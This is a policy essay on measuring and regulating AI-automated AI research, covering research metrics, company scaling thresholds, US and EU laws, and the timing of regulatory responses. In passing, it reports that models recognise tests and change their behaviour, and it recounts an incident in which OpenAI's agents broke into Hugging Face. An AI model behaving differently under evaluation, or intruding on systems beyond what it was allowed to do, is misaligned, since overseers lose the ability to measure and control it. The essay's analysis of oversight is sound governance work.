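| Performance on research tasks | Whether a model could do AI research | Anyone with full access to the model | Developers can train for the test or hold ability back |
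| AI's share of research | How much of the work AI does in practice | The developer | One remaining human task can set the pace |
| Research spending by input | Whether money is moving from people to AI agents | The developer, whose accounts an auditor can check | A company can choose the internal price of its own chips |
| Generation time | How soon one model helps to produce the next | The developer | Rounds overlap and have no agreed starting point |

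Training compute is the easiest measure to check, and legislators already use it to decide which companies a law covers. According to *The best AI bill Congress hasn't introduced yet*, a federal draft would apply to developers that train models with more than about 10²⁶ operations and have more than $500 million in yearly revenue. But a compute threshold, like a ban on large training runs, becomes less effective as algorithms improve. If algorithmic efficiency doubled every month, after a year a developer could match today's 10²⁶-operation model with about 2.4 × 10²² operations. The developer's training runs could therefore shrink even as its models improved faster than before.

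How a company uses its chips is more revealing. Chan and colleagues suggest measuring separately how much compute goes to training, experiments, customers and the company's own AI agents. If the agents' compute grows much faster than the customers', the company is probably automating its research and not just expanding. But companies treat these figures as secret, and many stopped disclosing even their training compute in 2024.

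Tests of research ability can give earlier warning, because a model must be able to do research before a company can hand that work over to it. Laboratories now publish good scores to attract customers and staff. Under a trigger-based rule they would have a reason to prefer low scores, so officials should run the tests themselves, with questions the developer has not seen. Officials would also need good agent software, since the same model can score very differently with different tools. Chan and colleagues add that models increasingly recognise when they are being tested and change their behaviour.

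Chan and colleagues propose measuring how much research AI does by using software to record how researchers spend their time, surveying staff after major decisions, such as launching a training run, and listing what agents may do without approval. The number of researchers is a poorer guide. People can become more valuable as AI takes over related tasks, so a laboratory might keep hiring until shortly before it no longer needed human researchers.

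Even an accurate figure for AI's share would be hard to interpret. Suppose AI does a share s of the work in no time and people do the rest at their old speed. Research then goes

1/(1 − s)

times as fast. At 90 percent that is ten times, at 95 percent twenty times, and at 99 percent a hundred times. An error of two percentage points makes little difference at 50 percent, but at 97 percent it leaves the speed-up anywhere between twentyfold and a hundredfold. The measurement is least informative when a regulator most needs it.

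Spending data could show how close a company is to self-sustaining acceleration. Cunningham and colleagues want to know how research budgets divide between people, data, experiments and running AI agents, and they found no data at all on the last of these. In their model, a one-point rise on Epoch AI's capability index increases research effort by about

γ × S,

where S is the share of research spending that goes on running AI agents, and γ measures how much a gain in capability is worth compared with running more agents. They put γ between 0.15 and 0.3. A company that spent $2 billion of a $10 billion research budget on agents would therefore gain at most about 6 percent per point, well short of the 15 percent that their rough calculation requires. With γ at 0.3, agents would have to take about half the budget to reach 15 percent. With γ at 0.15, even the whole budget would barely be enough.

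An auditor could check that share, which makes it an attractive trigger, but nobody knows what threshold to set. The range for γ comes from combining two studies that used different tasks and models, and the formula assumes that companies divide their budgets efficiently. On the highest estimate of how fast software improves, the requirement is only about 7 percent, and agents would need a quarter of the budget. A company that makes its own chips, as Google does, could also lower the reported share by charging its researchers a low price for them.

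Cunningham and colleagues suggest an easier check. Research managers could estimate how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be subjective, but would indicate whether a shortage of chips was slowing the loop.

Ord is most interested in the generation times of pretraining and of the reinforcement learning that follows it, in which a model learns from scored attempts at tasks. Doubling time is not a substitute for generation time. A laboratory that doubles capability every month has the same doubling time as one that increases it 4,096-fold once a year, but officials would have twelve times as many chances to inspect the first before capability had grown by the same amount. A rule would have to define a generation, perhaps as the time from a model's first use in research to the first such use of a successor it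 helped to build. Otherwise, a company could report longer generations by counting minor versions as the same model.

Companies might understate automation to avoid intervention, so Chan and colleagues want independent organisations to corroborate the figures. METR did something similar at Anthropic, but the public could not see most of its best evidence. Governments could receive such evidence in confidence. Chan and colleagues also mention reporting only industry-wide totals, which would protect secrets better but could hide one company getting ahead of the rest.

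None of these measurements has an obvious value that would indicate excessive risk, an objection that *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (2026) raises to the proposals by Chan and colleagues. Combining measurements helps. If AI takes part in more of a laboratory's high-stakes decisions while reviewers find more defects in AI-generated work, oversight is probably failing, however fast AI is progressing. That would justify intervention even if nobody could say whether runaway growth had begun.

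### The companies' own thresholds

The leading companies already have trigger-based rules, which they wrote themselves. Chan and colleagues compared the versions in force in March 2026.

Anthropic's threshold was AI that could "compress two years of 2018 – 2024 AI progress into a single year". Anthropic later acknowledged that readers could take this to mean doubling either the rate at which AI capabilities improve or researchers' productivity, and clarified the definition in version 3.1. Cotra estimates that doubling the rate of progress takes a fourfold to ninefold productivity gain from AI, so a company could double its researchers' productivity long before it doubled its rate of progress.

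Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), which the company calls a voluntary framework, provides for external review and published risk reports with redactions. Reviewers can publicly disagree with Anthropic, as METR did over whether the July models had already reached the early warning threshold, but they cannot order it to do anything.

OpenAI's 2025 Preparedness Framework has two levels, "High" and "Critical". A model reaches "High" when its effect is like giving every OpenAI researcher a very capable mid-career research engineer as an assistant, compared with what they had in 2024. The framework then requires stronger security. A model reaches "Critical" if it can work as a superhuman research scientist, or if it produces a generation's worth of improvement in a fifth of the time that took in 2024 and keeps this up for several months. OpenAI would then halt development until it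 had adequate safeguards.

The second test for "Critical" sets a limit on generation time, but it takes effect late. OpenAI gives four weeks as an example of a fifth of the time. If "several months" means three, the company could complete about three generations before the test was met.

Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework also has thresholds for machine learning research, and recommends high security for models that could significantly accelerate AI development. This security helps against thieves who might start a feedback loop elsewhere, but it does not slow a company that is running the loop itself.

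A company also decides whether it has crossed its own threshold. After OpenAI's agents broke into the AI company Hugging Face in July 2026, several outside experts thought the incident might have reached a "Critical" level in OpenAI's policy, according to *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta* (Nolan, 2026). OpenAI had not confirmed whether the incident reached that level. It deactivated the research prototype involved, which suggests it took the danger seriously, but outsiders could not settle the question.

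### What existing laws cover

The European Union's AI Act covers general-purpose models that companies place on the European market. Developers can show that they comply by following its code of practice, which requires signatories to consider self-improvement and the autonomous creation of AI systems as possible sources of loss of control. But the Act generally does not apply to research before a model reaches the market, so a company that used a model only in its own American laboratory could probably avoid these duties.

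California's frontier AI law, SB 53, covers developers' internal use of their own models. Chan and colleagues quote its requirement that large developers describe how they manage catastrophic risk from this use, including the risk of a model "circumventing oversight mechanisms". Developers must also send summaries of their internal-use assessments to the state's Office of Emergency Services, normally every three months. The law doesn't limit how much research AI may do or how fast it may improve.

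New York's RAISE Act, which was amended to be close to California's law, takes effect in January 2027 and gives developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. A gradual acceleration in AI research would not normally count as an incident, because research can speed up without anything going wrong.

Congress could replace these state rules. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) says the draft federal act could override the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois while giving CAISI a permanent legal basis. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) examines a leading developer's policy blueprint that would also override state laws but have CAISI measure recursive self-improvement. Replacing state laws with measurement by CAISI would improve monitoring only if CAISI could require information about internal models,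 a power the Monitoring Act alone would not give it.

The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, had agreed to hire outside auditors by the end of the year. The minimum standards for the companies' internal controls are due by January 31, 2027. Whether the auditors look closely at automated research may depend on those standards.

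### Nine months is a long time

California's quarterly schedule gives a realistic example of the timing problem. Suppose AI progress speeds up the day after a company completes a report. Officials find out three months later, then take six months to investigate, consult and issue an order. They act nine months after the change. If capability doubles every twelve months, it has grown by a factor of

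2^(9/12) ≈ 1.7.

If it doubles every month, it has grown 2⁹-fold, or 512-fold, and the order concerns models that the company replaced long ago.

The table shows the longest delay under several arrangements and how much growth occurs during it. The middle column uses the estimate by Genewein and colleagues that effective compute grows about tenfold a year, doubling every 3.6 months.

| Reports and response | Longest delay | Doubling every 12 months | Tenfold a year | Doubling every month |
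|---|---|---|---|---|
| Twice a year, six-month response | 12 months | 2-fold | 10-fold | 4,096-fold |
| Quarterly, six-month response | 9 months | 1.7-fold | 5.6-fold | 512-fold |
| Monthly, six-month response | 7 months | 1.5-fold | 3.8-fold | 128-fold |
| Quarterly, one-month response | 4 months | 1.3-fold | 2.2-fold | 16-fold |
| Monthly, one-month response | 2 months | 1.1-fold | 1.5-fold | 4-fold |

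Moving from quarterly to monthly reports saves two months, while preparing the response in advance saves five. A legislature that wants to act quickly should therefore decide beforehand what happens when a company crosses a threshold, not just ask for more reports. The federal draft's twice-yearly audits may be enough to check a company's safety procedures but would be far too infrequent to catch a sudden acceleration.

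Governments can act faster when they already have the legal power. Nolan reports that export controls led to the suspension of Anthropic's Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models for several weeks in the summer of 2026, and that officials forced OpenAI to delay the full release of GPT-5.6. Those measures controlled who could use the models. To slow a feedback loop, officials would need similar power over research inside AI companies.

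Regulators could also set the threshold low enough to allow for the delay. With a nine-month delay and yearly doubling, a threshold at about 60 percent of the dangerous level leaves enough time. With monthly doubling, the threshold would have to be 1/512 of that level, where it might catch models that nobody considers dangerous. Changing what regulators measure would not solve this problem if the response takes six months.

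A rule that slows every round would depend less on detection. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* mentions a proposal by Lifland and colleagues for a mandatory lag before a company may use a new model for AI research. A three-month lag would allow at most three rounds in nine months. If each round doubled capability, total growth would be eightfold instead of 512-fold. The lag would also delay safety research, and it would not limit how much a model improved in a single round. Inspectors would still have to check that nobody used the new model early, but they would not have to measure the speed of progress.

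### Objections to monitoring

As Ord shows, no finite set of measurements can prove that growth will explode or rule it out. Near the borderline, a small change in the strength of the feedback loop can turn a slowdown into an explosion, and measurements of intelligence are too noisy to detect that change. This is a strong objection to requiring proof of an intelligence explosion before regulators can act. But a regulator needs to know only whether growth could outpace its response over the next few months, and recent growth is much better evidence of that than of an eventual explosion. Since even short forecasts will sometimes be wrong, the first threshold should impose duties that are easy to lift, such as monthly reports or a resident inspector.

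A company might cross a threshold before anyone notices, because most of the measures that Chan and colleagues propose record automation that has already happened. The July break-in is also a warning, because Hugging Face detected and contained the attack days before OpenAI connected it with its own tests. Early tests of research ability would help, and so would putting the burden of proof on the developer. Once a model came close to a threshold, the company could not use it more widely in research until it showed that the threshold had not been crossed. This rule would produce some false alarms, but the resulting delays would usually be short.

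The work could also move abroad. Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* reports that American laboratories and policymakers fear a slowdown at home would let China take the lead. Few companies would leave a country just to avoid filing reports, and regulators in a large market could require reports from any company that sold there. But an order to slow down, like a national ban, could drive the work abroad.

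Slowing the frontier therefore requires an international agreement, as "Pacing the Frontier" recognises. Ball thought an agreement between the United States and China would be enough to begin with. It would probably have to start with training compute, despite its weaknesses, because inspectors can count a rival's chips more easily than they can verify how much of its research is done by AI.

Finally, like a ban, a slowdown could protect the leading companies, some of which are asking for a way to bring it about. Fortune noted that Anthropic, then worth almost $1 trillion, was preparing to go public when it made its June appeal.

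Jeremy Howard, an AI researcher quoted by Willison (2026), argued that a leading company that wants a slowdown should stop using its best model for frontier research and let everyone else use it. Howard does not want a slowdown, but he thought this would stop the frontier from advancing and prevent a dangerous imbalance of power. The policy would reduce the leader's advantage, but the frontier could still advance, because a rival could use the model to build a better one. The restriction would then apply to the rival, and a third company could use the rival's model in the same way.

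Monitoring carries less of this danger than a slowdown, as long as only the largest developers have to report. If officials also limit the pace of research, they should set the limits themselves rather than let the leading companies negotiate them, and should check whether the gap between those companies and their competitors is widening.
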